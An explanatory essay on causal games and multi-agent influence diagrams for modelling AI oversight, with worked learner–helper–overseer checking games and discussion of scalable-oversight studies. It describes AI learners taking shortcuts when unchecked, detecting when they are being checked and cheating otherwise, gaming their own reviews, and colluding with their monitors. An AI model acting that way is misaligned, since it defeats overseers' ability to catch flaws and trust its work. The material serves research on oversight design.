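# Causal games and multi-agent influence diagrams for overseeing learning agents with AI helpers

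## The learner, the helper and the overseer

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph of a game. It shows what each player can choose, what they see when they choose, and which outcomes affect their payoff. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causes, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed the rules, the payoffs or the information. AI safety researchers use these models to study whether the incentives favour good behaviour when a person supervises one AI system with the help of another.

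Writing code is a clear example. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a request to ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's path began with that string. This looks right, but it also allows files in a neighbouring directory named, say, "/safedir_old". CriticGPT, a second model that OpenAI had trained to critique code, pointed out the flaw. When contractors planted bugs in code, CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with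 Python and took around fifty minutes per example. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught about as many bugs.

That study measured the quality of critiques. Once the critiques feed back into training, the critic and the coding model are in a game, because what is best for each depends on what the other does. If the critic finds security holes but never looks at error handling, training puts no pressure on the coding model to handle errors well. The critic, in turn, wastes effort if it searches for bugs that the coding model no longer writes.

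OpenAI has met this problem in practice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its code reviewer, which handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model with different tasks, and the developers watch for signs that the model learns to "subtly game or avoid its own checks". They don't measure this directly. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in machine-written and human-written code, and so far they see no meaningful weakening. This proxy is weak because a falling rate of complaints would be equally consistent with better code and better-hidden bugs.

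### Who supervises whom

The *learner* is the AI system whose behaviour is shaped by feedback and needs to be overseen. The *helper* is an AI system that checks the learner's work or gives the overseer information about it. The *overseer* is the human, or a fixed rule standing in for the human, that assigns approval or reward based on the information it receives. One model can fill two of these roles, as at OpenAI, and a suite of automated tests can act as overseer. Unlike card players, overseers set the other players' rewards, and they may be able to restore a model to a saved state and question it afresh. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds a proof protocol on this kind of rewinding. The protocol's guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer does not rewind.

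*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on work that an unaided human cannot judge reliably. Definitions differ over who does the supervising. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe humans supervising systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task needs. Trębacz, in a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, asked that the human ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Guan and colleagues speak of a weak "verifier", which may be a person or a weaker model, while Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describes weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Engels treats oversight as a contest between players of unequal skill and measures the gap in Elo points, the chess scale on which a lead of 400 ordinarily means winning about ten games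 in eleven. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate for a chain of overseers was 51.7% in debate and 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code. Good rules alone therefore do not ensure successful oversight if one side plays much better than the other.

An unreliable helper can still be useful. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often made mistakes. The assisted participants beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment was small (ten participants, with results from eight), and the assistant was both the helper and the system being overseen. Nobody retrained it during the experiment, so it could not adapt to the people questioning it.

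How much scalable oversight is in use depends on the definition. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Trębacz presents OpenAI's reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Both can be true if "protocol" means a scheme with defined moves and payoffs, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments for engineers, which is a less formal arrangement.

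The names of the roles also vary. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a "solver" writes a Python program or declines to. An "auditor" reads the program and either writes one test meant to make it fail or lets it through.

| Setting | Learner | Helper | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code critiques (McAleese and colleagues) | ChatGPT | CriticGPT | Paid contractor |
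| Solver and auditor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Solver | Auditor | Test suite, with rewards that a "principal" chooses |
| Assisted question answering (Bowman and colleagues) | Chat assistant | The same assistant | Non-expert participant |
| Debate (as Guan and colleagues describe it) | Each debater | The opposing debater | Verifier |

### Other meanings of "helper"

Machine-learning papers also use "helper" for systems that are not involved in judging another AI. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), the helper must work out what another agent wants. The helper and a "prime" agent, which stands in for a human, collect objects on a strip of five cells, but only the prime knows which objects are good. Both agents train on the prime's reward. With a helper, the prime made 3.98 moves per episode instead of 29.48, and its average reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29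 out of 10. Assistance games similarly involve a machine that serves a human whose goal it does not fully know.

*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) describes a helper that watches another agent cross a small grid, infers where that agent is heading, and can take a small penalty to open a gap in a wall. The assisted agent does not know that the helper exists. Its average return rose from −5.85 with the wall closed to −4.59 with the best-trained helpers, close to the optimum of −4.47.

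In both experiments, the helper gains when the agent it assists gains. In an oversight game, the helper works for the overseer, so it must sometimes report a flaw even when the learner loses its reward as a result. A helper like Keurulainen's could do harm if it were paired with a learner whose goal is a high rating, because it would open shortcuts to that rating.

### Graphs, payoffs and equilibria

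A *Bayesian network* is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The product of these tables gives the probability of any combination of values. For example, a network might have an arrow from "flaw" to "complaint". If 20% of programs have a flaw, and a critic complains about 90% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones, then a program that receives a complaint has a flaw with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

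The graph alone, without any numbers, shows which quantities carry no information about each other. The test for this is *d-separation*, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the standard definition. A set of known variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

- The path runs through a known variable in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), with B known.
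- The path runs through a collider (A → B ← C), where neither B nor anything downstream of B is known.

Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent, given what is known, in every distribution that fits the graph. In a fork, one variable causes two others. If a task's difficulty causes both the learner's flaws and the rater's mistakes, the flaws and mistakes are dependent until the difficulty is known. In a collider, two variables cause a third, and observing the third can make them dependent. For example, a flaw and an overzealous critic may be unrelated, but either can cause a complaint. Once a complaint has arrived, learning that the critic is overzealous makes a flaw less likely. An arrow is a weaker assumption than a missing arrow because it only permits dependence.

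*Expected utility* is the average of a player's payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The payoffs below have the structure of Agarwal and colleagues' solver–auditor model, but the numbers are made up for illustration. The learner gains 1 by cutting corners and loses 4 if the helper checks that answer. If the helper checks with probability q, cutting corners changes the learner's expected utility by 1 − 4q compared with working carefully. The helper gains 3 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for every check, and loses another 1 if the checked answer is sound.

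A *best response* is a policy that maximises a player's expected utility, given what the others do. If the helper checks one answer in ten, cutting corners is worth 0.6 and the learner does it, but if the helper checks half of them, cutting corners is worth −1 and the learner works carefully. A player using a *mixed strategy* picks among options at random with set probabilities. For example, the helper might check each answer with probability one quarter.

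In a *Nash equilibrium* no player gains by changing its own policy alone. This game has no equilibrium in which both players act predictably. If the learner is always careful, checking is wasted effort, so the helper stops. The learner then cuts corners, the helper resumes checking, and the learner becomes careful again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the helper checks a quarter of the answers, so the learner gains nothing by cutting corners. The learner is careful half the time, so a check is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 − 1 = 0 to the helper.

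Doubling the learner's penalty from 4 to 8 lowers the equilibrium rate of checking to one in eight. The learner is still careful only half the time, because that share depends only on the helper's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that stronger penalties can weaken auditing. In this example, raising the helper's reward for a catch from 3 to 9 increases the share of careful work to 80%.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* arises when one player, the leader, commits to a policy first and the others respond to it. If the overseer fixes the rate of checking slightly above one quarter, the learner is careful every time. If the helper sets the rate to suit itself, it does better just below one quarter, where the learner always cuts corners and the helper gets about 0.5 per answer for catching it. The outcome depends a good deal on who leads, and the leader need not share the overseer's goals. *Cross-Agent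 Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), for instance, analyses an idealised case in which the generator leads, and a helpful and a "sneaky" searcher respond to it.

### Where the diagrams came from

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s by adding decisions and payoffs to a network of uncertain quantities, and in the 1980s Ross Shachter and others worked out how to solve them directly. Those diagrams had a single decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) divided the decisions and payoffs among several players, largely because the usual ways of writing down a game hide much of its structure. From 2019, a group around Tom Everitt at DeepMind used causal influence diagrams, whose arrows stand for causes, to study what an AI system has an incentive to do. *Progress on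 Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes the early results and the first steps towards including several agents. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues combined the multi-agent and causal approaches in causal games. Oversight was one of many possible applications, and their own case study is about insurance pricing.

### The claim to test

These tools matter for oversight because of the hope that self-interested learners will tend to behave safely if safe behaviour is an equilibrium of the oversight game. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes close to this idea when it calls for incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. The argument is attractive because it does not require the learner to have good values and might still hold as the learner becomes more capable.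 A model can also be "self-interested" without thinking about its rewards. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable.

Some results support the first half of the claim. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that a safe equilibrium with minimal oversight exists between a human and an agent if their interaction is a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. Results in the solver–auditor model are more mixed. The outcome that most people would want, a careful learner and an idle helper, is an equilibrium only if the learner gains nothing by cutting corners. Careful work under constant checking can be an equilibrium, but only if the helper loses nothing on balance by checking, even when it finds no fault, and the overseer may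 not have the resources for that many checks.

It is harder still to infer from an equilibrium how agents will tend to behave. Agarwal and colleagues note that players who start near their mixed equilibrium do not in general converge to it, so they change the rewards during training. With fixed rewards, the share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program stayed at about 60%. With a controller that switched among eight sets of rewards, it fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Each method was tested in only one training run, on a model with seven billion parameters, and on a separate benchmark the solver kept its errors down partly by declining far more problems. The result suggests that incentives affect behaviour, but the designers improved it by continually changing the game rather than by finding a safe equilibrium and leaving the players to it.

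A learner and a helper might also collude. AISI's list of open problems includes how to prevent collusion between an AI agent and the system monitoring it, which notion of equilibrium suits players that can make credible commitments, and what exactly it would mean for two AI models to be independent. The last question is a problem for any laboratory that uses the same model to write code and to review it.

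## Drawing the game: multi-agent influence diagrams

Whether careful work is an equilibrium can depend on details that a verbal description of an oversight scheme leaves out. The helper might or might not see the learner's work before deciding whether to check it, and the overseer might judge the work itself or only the helper's report. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) shows each of these differences by including or omitting a particular arrow.

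### The parts of a diagram

In the definition that Hammond and colleagues take over from Koller and Milch, a MAID consists of:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a directed acyclic graph, that is, one without cycles;
- a division of the nodes into *chance nodes* (quantities that no player chooses), *decision nodes* (choices, each belonging to one player) and *utility nodes* (payoffs, each belonging to one player);
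- a probability table, as in a Bayesian network, for every chance node and utility node.

Decision nodes have no table because the players choose their values. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the player knows the value of the node at the other end when it chooses. Drawings often use dotted lines for these links, circles or ovals for chance nodes, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node may depend on the one at the other end, but the arrow need not represent a cause unless the MAID is a causal game.

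In Koller and Milch's version, the values of a utility node's parents determine the payoff exactly, and no arrow may leave a utility node. A player therefore can't observe a payoff directly. If a learner sees its reward before its next attempt, the modeller has to add a chance node for the reward signal and draw an information link from it to the learner's next decision. A player may have several utility nodes, and its total payoff is their sum.

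*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) reserves "diagram" for the graph and calls the graph with its numbers an "influence model". The distinction is useful because some conclusions follow from the graph alone and hold for any payoffs. Most authors use "MAID" for both.

A *decision rule* gives the probability of each option in every *decision context*, which is a combination of values the player might see when it chooses. All of a player's decision rules make up its *policy*, and all the players' policies make up a *policy profile*.

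### The checking game

The *checking game* is an invented example, simpler than the solver–auditor model and with different payoffs. The learner either does honest work, which subtracts 0.4 from its payoff, or takes a shortcut, which subtracts nothing. The helper either checks the work, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff, or skips the check. A check always finds a shortcut, and finding one adds 1 to the helper's payoff. Neither player sees the other's choice. The overseer is a fixed rule that approves the work unless a check has found a shortcut, and approval adds 1 to the learner's payoff.

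| Node | Kind | Arrows from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Learner's decision | None | Honest or shortcut |
| Check | Helper's decision | None | Check or skip |
| Finding | Chance | Work, Check | Yes if the learner took a shortcut and the helper checked, otherwise no |
| Approval | Chance | Finding | Yes if Finding is no, otherwise no |
| Learner's payoff | Learner's utility | Work, Approval | 1 for approval, minus 0.4 for honest work |
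| Helper's payoff | Helper's utility | Check, Finding | 1 for a finding, minus 0.2 for a check |

Finding and Approval count as chance nodes even though every probability in their tables is 0 or 1. If checks missed one shortcut in ten, only one row of Finding's table would change. Giving the overseer interests of its own, such as getting through the queue quickly, would be a bigger change. The overseer would become a third player with its own utility node, and Approval would become its decision node, with an information link from Finding.

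The missing arrows carry much of the content. Without an arrow from Work to Check, the helper can't aim its checks at shortcuts. Without an arrow from Work to Approval, bad work affects the verdict only if the helper finds it. Multiplying out the tables gives these payoffs:

| Learner | Helper | Learner's payoff | Helper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Check | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest | Skip | 0.6 | 0 |
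| Shortcut | Check | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut | Skip | 1 | 0 |

### From policies to expected payoffs

A decision rule has exactly the same form as a probability table. Once every player has a policy, each decision node can therefore take its decision rule as its table and become a chance node, and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. For a policy profile π, the probability of any full set of values is the product

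P(values; π) = ∏ P(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π(d | pa(D)),

where the first product runs over the chance and utility nodes V, the second runs over the decision nodes D, and pa(·) stands for the values of a node's parents. Player i's expected utility is then

EUᵢ(π) = Σ Σ U(pa(U)) × P(pa(U); π),

where the outer sum runs over player i's utility nodes U and the inner sum over every combination of values that the parents of U can take.

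Suppose that in the checking game the learner takes the shortcut 30% of the time and the helper checks 50% of the time. There are no information links, so a single probability describes each decision rule. The parents of the learner's payoff are Work and Approval. Honest work, which the overseer always approves, has probability 0.7 and a payoff of 0.6. A shortcut is taken and approved with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a payoff of 1. A shortcut is taken and rejected with the same probability, for a payoff of 0. The learner's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.57.

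The parents of the helper's payoff are Check and Finding. With probability 0.15 the helper checks and finds a shortcut, and gains 0.8. With probability 0.35 it checks honest work and loses 0.2. Otherwise it gets nothing, so its expected utility is 0.15 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.05. These policies aren't an equilibrium, because the learner could raise its expected utility to 0.6 by always working honestly.

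We can also use the same Bayesian network to calculate quantities that aren't in the players' payoffs. Under these policies, the overseer approves 85% of the work, and about 18% of the approved work (0.15 / 0.85) is shortcuts. The people running the scheme probably care most about that 18%, but neither utility node includes it, so an equilibrium of the checking game is not necessarily a good outcome for them.

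### What a game tree hides

A game with several moves is traditionally drawn as a *game tree*, or extensive form. The tree starts from a single point and branches at every choice and chance event, with the players' payoffs at the leaves. If a player can't tell which of several points it has reached, the tree groups those points into an *information set*.

In the tree for the checking game, the learner's choice has two branches, each leading to a choice by the helper. The helper's two decision points form one information set because the helper can't see what the learner did. The tree's four leaves have the payoffs in the table above. This tree puts the learner first, but a tree with the helper first would describe the same game. Neither tree shows that the verdict depends on the work only through the helper's finding.

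Hammond and colleagues make the comparison with a hiring game. A worker is hard-working or lazy by nature and decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to make an offer. The game tree has eight leaves and shows the algorithm's choice at four points, grouped into two information sets, while the MAID shows that choice as one node. In the MAID, no arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision because the algorithm doesn't observe temperament, and none runs from the degree to the company's payoff because the company doesn't value degrees in themselves.

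A reader could work out from the tree that the company is indifferent to the degree itself, but only by comparing leaves. In the numerical version of the game, the company gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, whether or not the worker has a degree. An overseer who can see a model's explanation but not whether its work is sound is in much the same position as the company. It matters a good deal whether a scheme rewards the explanation itself or uses it only as evidence, and the diagrams of the two schemes differ by one arrow.

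### When the diagram is smaller

Koller and Milch's main example of a saving in size is a road being built from north to south through undeveloped land. The plots along its two sides belong to n landowners. When the road reaches their plot, each owner decides what to build, knowing how suitable their own land is and what the neighbours immediately to the north have built on both sides of the road. An owner's payoff depends on their own land and building and on the buildings directly north, south and across the road.

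The tree has to branch on all n pieces of private information and all n decisions. With three possible values for each, it has 3²ⁿ leaves, or 6,561 for four owners. In the 2001 version of their paper, Koller and Milch went up to 34 owners, for whom the tree would have 3⁶⁸ leaves, or nearly 3 × 10³². The usual alternative, a table with an entry for every combination of deterministic policies, is even larger. By Koller and Milch's formula, it needs 3⁶⁰ entries for just four owners.

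In the MAID, each owner adds one chance node, one decision node and one utility node. A decision has at most three parents and therefore at most 27 contexts. A payoff depends on at most five quantities, so its table has at most 243 rows. For 34 owners, all the tables and decision rules total fewer than 10,000 rows. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners because each owner deals only with near neighbours. A long line of coding agents, each of which sees only the previous agent's changes, could have a similar structure.

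This saving disappears if the players see too much. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, changed the road game so that owners can see every building to the north. An owner in row k then faces 3²ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, which is more than 5 × 10¹⁵ in the seventeenth row. The drawing is still fairly compact, but the decision rules are too large to write down. Payoff tables also become too large when payoffs depend on everyone's choices at once, since a utility node with 30 yes-or-no parents has over a billion rows. The diagram saves nothing in the checking game, because both payoffs depend on both decisions and the tree has only four leaves.

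Milch and Koller give an algorithm that removes information links while ensuring that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. In the extended road game, it brings each owner back to at most 27 contexts. However, removing links can eliminate equilibria in which the players coordinate using something irrelevant to their payoffs, and in some games every player would prefer one of these. This is a reason for caution when modelling collusion. If an oversight game has several equilibria, a learner and a helper might use an arbitrary feature of the prompt to coordinate on one of them, and a diagram without that feature couldn't represent the arrangement.

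Trees can also be smaller than diagrams when the moves available depend on what happened earlier. If a helper may question a learner for up to ten rounds and can stop after any of them, a tree of only the helper's decisions to stop or continue has 11 leaves, one for each stopping point and one for never stopping. A naive MAID would have ten yes-or-no decisions, each with links from all the earlier ones. The last decision would therefore have 512 contexts, only one of which can arise.

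Koller and Milch warn that a naive MAID of such an asymmetric game can be exponentially larger than the tree, whereas Hammond and colleagues say that a MAID need never be larger. Both are right, because the MAID one would draw first is not always the smallest one possible. For example, if the helper learns nothing between rounds, a single node with 11 options can replace all ten decision nodes. Hammond and colleagues do accept, though, that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better.

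### What the players remember

A player has *perfect recall* if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, it remembers all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them. In the diagram, each of the player's decisions then has information links from all its earlier decisions and from their parents. Both players in the checking game have perfect recall because each chooses only once.

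AI systems often lack it. A company might run one helper model on two files in separate sessions that share no information. Suppose the company has the budget for one check and rewards the helper only if exactly one of the two files is checked. The helper could always check the first file, but the learner would then know that it could safely cheat on the second. If each session instead checked with probability one half, exactly one check would take place only half the time. The helper needs a single coin toss whose result is available to both sessions, but the diagram has no node for one.

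This affects whether an equilibrium exists. The policies defined above are *behavioural* policies, in which a player randomises separately at each decision, and a forgetful player may need to coordinate its random choices in a way that no behavioural policy allows. Assuming perfect recall removes this difficulty but can greatly increase the number of contexts a policy must cover, since a player that remembers ten earlier yes-or-no facts has 1,024 contexts at its next decision.

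*Sufficient recall* is a weaker condition than perfect recall. One decision is strategically relevant to another if the best rule for the second can depend on the rule used at the first. A player has sufficient recall if relevance among its own decisions has no cycles. Perfect recall guarantees this. If a player remembers what it did and everything it knew at the time, the rule behind that earlier choice no longer affects what it should do now, so relevance can only run from later decisions to earlier ones.

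A forgetful player can still have sufficient recall. If the company pays the helper separately for each of two unrelated files, the best rule in one session doesn't depend on the rule in the other. If the company pays for exactly one check in total, each session's best rule depends on the other's, so the helper lacks sufficient recall. Hammond and colleagues cite the result that every MAID with sufficient recall has at least one Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. A game without sufficient recall may still have one, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

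Treating each session as a separate player with the same payoffs guarantees sufficient recall, because each player makes only one decision. But if both sessions run the same model, further training can change them together. The separate players could then be at a Nash equilibrium even though changing both at once would raise their payoffs. A similar issue arises in Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol, where the overseer erases the model's memory between questions.

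### Related kinds of model

Several other formalisms have similar names or uses. In a *graphical game*, as Littman, Kearns and Singh describe it, each node is a whole player and each edge represents an interaction between two players. The checking game would be two nodes joined by an edge. Graphical games save space when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. With 20 players and two options each, a full payoff table has about a million entries per player, but a player affected by only three others needs just 16. The graph doesn't show what players know when they choose or how their choices lead to payoffs, which are usually the points in dispute in oversight.

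A *Markov game* describes play over many steps. At each step, the current state and the players' actions determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In the standard version, everyone sees the state. The Markov potential games in *The Oversight Game* are one type of Markov game. Markov games suit a learner and a helper that interact repeatedly, possibly indefinitely, under unchanging rules. A MAID has a fixed, finite set of nodes, so it would need new decision and payoff nodes for every step. But its information links can differ between steps, and it can split a state into separate quantities that different players see.

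*Networks of influence diagrams* model players who understand the game differently. Hammond and colleagues describe them as graphs whose nodes represent the players' mental models. One node might hold the checking game as set out above, while another holds the learner's mistaken version, in which checks miss half of all shortcuts. The network can also record what the helper believes about the learner's beliefs. The usual equilibrium analysis of a single MAID doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that both players respond to the same diagram with the same numbers.

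## Solving the game: strategic relevance, equilibria and subgames

Solving a game means finding its equilibria, which is much easier when some decisions can be settled without knowing how the players will make the others. In the checking game, the learner can't tell whether a shortcut is worth taking without knowing how often the helper checks. This kind of dependence is called strategic relevance, and Koller and Milch show how to find it from the diagram alone, without numerical payoffs.

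### Which decisions depend on which

A decision D *strategically relies* on another decision D′ if a rule for D that is optimal under some policy profile can stop being optimal when only the rule at D′ changes. D′ is then relevant to D.

In Koller and Milch's example, a tree in Bob's garden blocks his neighbour Alice's view of the ocean. Alice can poison the tree, Bob can call a tree doctor if he sees that the tree is sick, and Alice later decides whether to build a patio. Poisoning the tree is pointless if Bob would have it treated, so Alice's decision about the poison relies on Bob's decision about the doctor. Bob's decision doesn't rely on hers, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and its chance of survival depends on its condition, whatever the cause.

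Contexts that never arise can make one agent's rule seem relevant to another's decision when it isn't. Suppose the helper sees the work before deciding whether to check it, and the learner is always honest. "Never check" is then an optimal rule for the helper, because its plans for dealing with shortcuts make no difference. If the learner switches to shortcuts, the same rule becomes a bad one. But the helper doesn't need to know the learner's rule, since checking only shortcuts is best whatever the learner does. Hammond and colleagues (2021) include an extra condition in the definition to handle such cases.

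The graphical test for relevance is *s-reachability*. It has three steps:

1. Add a new parent to D′, with no other connections. This stands for anything that might change the rule at D′.
2. Treat D as known, along with everything its player sees when choosing.
3. Look for an unblocked path from the new parent to a utility node that belongs to D's player and lies downstream of D.

If such a path exists, D′ is s-reachable from D. The test works because a player choosing at D compares expected payoffs given what it knows, so the rule at D′ matters only if it could change those expectations.

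In the checking game, Check is s-reachable from Work because a new parent of Check would have a path through Check, Finding and Approval to the learner's payoff, and Work, the only node known when the learner chooses, isn't on that path. Work is also s-reachable from Check, because a new parent of Work would have a path through Work and Finding to the helper's payoff, and knowing Check doesn't block it. Each decision therefore relies on the other. If we add an information link from Work to Check, the helper knows Work when choosing, which blocks the path to the helper's payoff. Only the learner then still needs to know the other player's rule.

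Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound, meaning that if D′ isn't s-reachable from D, then D doesn't rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. They also prove a form of completeness, in that if D′ is s-reachable from D, some choice of probabilities and payoffs for the same graph makes D rely on D′. Other choices can remove the dependence. For instance, if shortcuts took more effort than honest work, the learner would always be honest, whatever the checking rate, but the graph would be the same.

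A player who sees a decision may still need to know the rule behind it. In a card game that Koller and Milch describe, one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet before deciding whether to bet too. The second player needs to know the first player's rule to infer what a bet reveals about the card. In the graph, the bet is a collider between the card and the new parent, so knowing the bet opens the path between them. The hiring game has the same structure. The algorithm sees the degree, but what the degree reveals about temperament depends on which workers choose to go to university.

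A helper that sees only the learner's explanation is in this position too. If the learner knows whether its code is correct and chooses how confident to sound, the helper can't interpret that confidence without knowing in which cases the learner expresses it. Showing the helper the work itself can remove this dependence, but showing it a report the learner chose generally doesn't.

### Solving the decisions in order

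A *relevance graph* has one node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. (Koller and Milch's 2003 version draws the arrows in the opposite direction.) If the graph has no cycles, we can start with a decision that relies on no others, find its best rule, and then repeatedly move to a decision that relies only on those already solved. In the story of Alice and Bob, we solve the tree doctor decision first, then the patio, then the poison. This resembles backward induction, the usual method for games in which everyone sees every move, but it works even though Bob can't see whether Alice poisoned the tree.

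When the graph has cycles, Koller and Milch collect the decisions into groups. Two decisions belong to the same group if each can be reached from the other by following arrows. There are never cycles between groups, so the algorithm can solve one group at a time:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that puts some probability on every option.
2. Choose an unsolved group that relies on no other unsolved group.
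3. Turn all decisions outside the group into chance nodes, using their current rules, and find a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that remains.
4. Keep the resulting rules and move on to the next group.

In the third step, the algorithm converts the smaller game into a game tree and passes it to an ordinary solver. Koller and Milch prove that the final policy profile is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if every player has perfect recall. They need this assumption because a player might have decisions in several groups. Each group's solution ensures that the player can't gain by changing its rules in that group alone, but a player without perfect recall might still gain by changing rules in two groups at once.

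Solving the game in groups can save a lot of computation. In the road-building game, each owner's decision relies on those of the owners across the road and directly to the south, but not on the decision to the north, which the owner has already seen. Each group is therefore a pair of owners facing each other. With 34 owners, the algorithm solves 17 small games instead of one enormous tree, and in 2001 this took about 81 minutes.

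Dividing a game into groups doesn't help when every decision belongs to the same group, as in the checking game. Koller and Milch left open whether an algorithm could exploit the structure inside a group. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006) presented the first algorithm to use the finer structure of MAIDs and reported that it could solve much larger games than earlier methods could.

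### The equilibrium of the checking game

As in the solver–auditor example, no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because one player always wants to change.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability of a check and s the probability of a shortcut. Honest work gives the learner 0.6. A shortcut gives it 1 if the helper skips the check and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − q. The learner randomises only if these are equal:

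0.6 = 1 − q, so q = 0.4.

A check costs the helper 0.2 and earns 1 if there is a shortcut to find, so its expected value is s − 0.2. Skipping is worth 0. The helper randomises only if

s − 0.2 = 0, so s = 0.2.

The helper therefore checks 40% of the work, and 20% of the work consists of shortcuts. The two choices are independent, so undetected shortcuts make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all work. The overseer rejects the 8% in which a check finds a shortcut and approves the other 92%, so about 13% of the work it approves consists of shortcuts.

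This equilibrium isn't safe. On average, the learner earns 0.6, the same as it would by always working honestly, and the helper earns zero because its rewards only just offset what it loses by checking.

### Changing who sees what

Suppose the helper can see the learner's choice before it acts, but the overseer won't reject work without proof, and producing the proof still reduces the helper's payoff by 0.2. A code reviewer, for example, might recognise a bug at a glance but have to write a failing test to demonstrate it. The diagram gains an arrow from Work to Check, which removes the cycle from the relevance graph, so we can solve the helper's decision first. Proving a shortcut is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the helper, while checking honest work is worth −0.2, so it checks every shortcut and no honest work. The learner then gets 0 from a shortcut and 0.6 from honest work, so it works honestly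 and the helper never checks.

We can instead remove that arrow and let the learner see whether it is being checked, perhaps because the checking software leaves a file in the learner's working directory. When the learner sees that it will be checked, it is honest, because honesty gives it 0.6 and the shortcut gives it 0. Otherwise it takes the shortcut, which gives it 1 rather than 0.6. A check therefore never finds anything and lowers the helper's utility by 0.2, so the helper never checks and the learner always takes the shortcut.

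| Information | Which decision relies on the other | Work checked | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player sees the other's choice | Each relies on the other | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Helper sees the work | Work relies on Check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learner sees the check | Check relies on Work | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All three games have the same payoffs, and in two of them the helper never checks. An observer who saw only the number of checks, or only the number of shortcuts caught, couldn't tell perfect behaviour from complete failure.

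Occasional leaks are harmful too. Suppose the learner sees whether it is being checked in a fraction λ of cases, and the helper doesn't know which ones. In the leaked cases, the learner behaves as before, being honest only when there is a check. In the others, it still randomises only if the helper checks 40% of the time. Undetected shortcuts then make up a fraction 0.12 + 0.6λ of the work, so they rise from 12% to 18% if one case in ten leaks. If more than 80% of cases leak, checks find too few shortcuts to be worthwhile, and the helper stops checking.

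Economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden state a similar secrecy condition in a working paper of October 2026. According to Market Business News, they model a provider that sets an AI agent's objective and chooses when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an unauthorised action and spend effort on hiding it. Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions:

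- the evidence survives attempts to conceal it;
- the agent doesn't learn whether it has been selected for an audit before it acts;
- the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

The secrecy condition has an additional role in the checking game because the helper chooses its own checking rate. With a fixed rate of 40%, a learner that could see the checks would take the shortcut in the 60% of cases without a check. If a self-interested helper chose the rate, that learner would take the shortcut every time.

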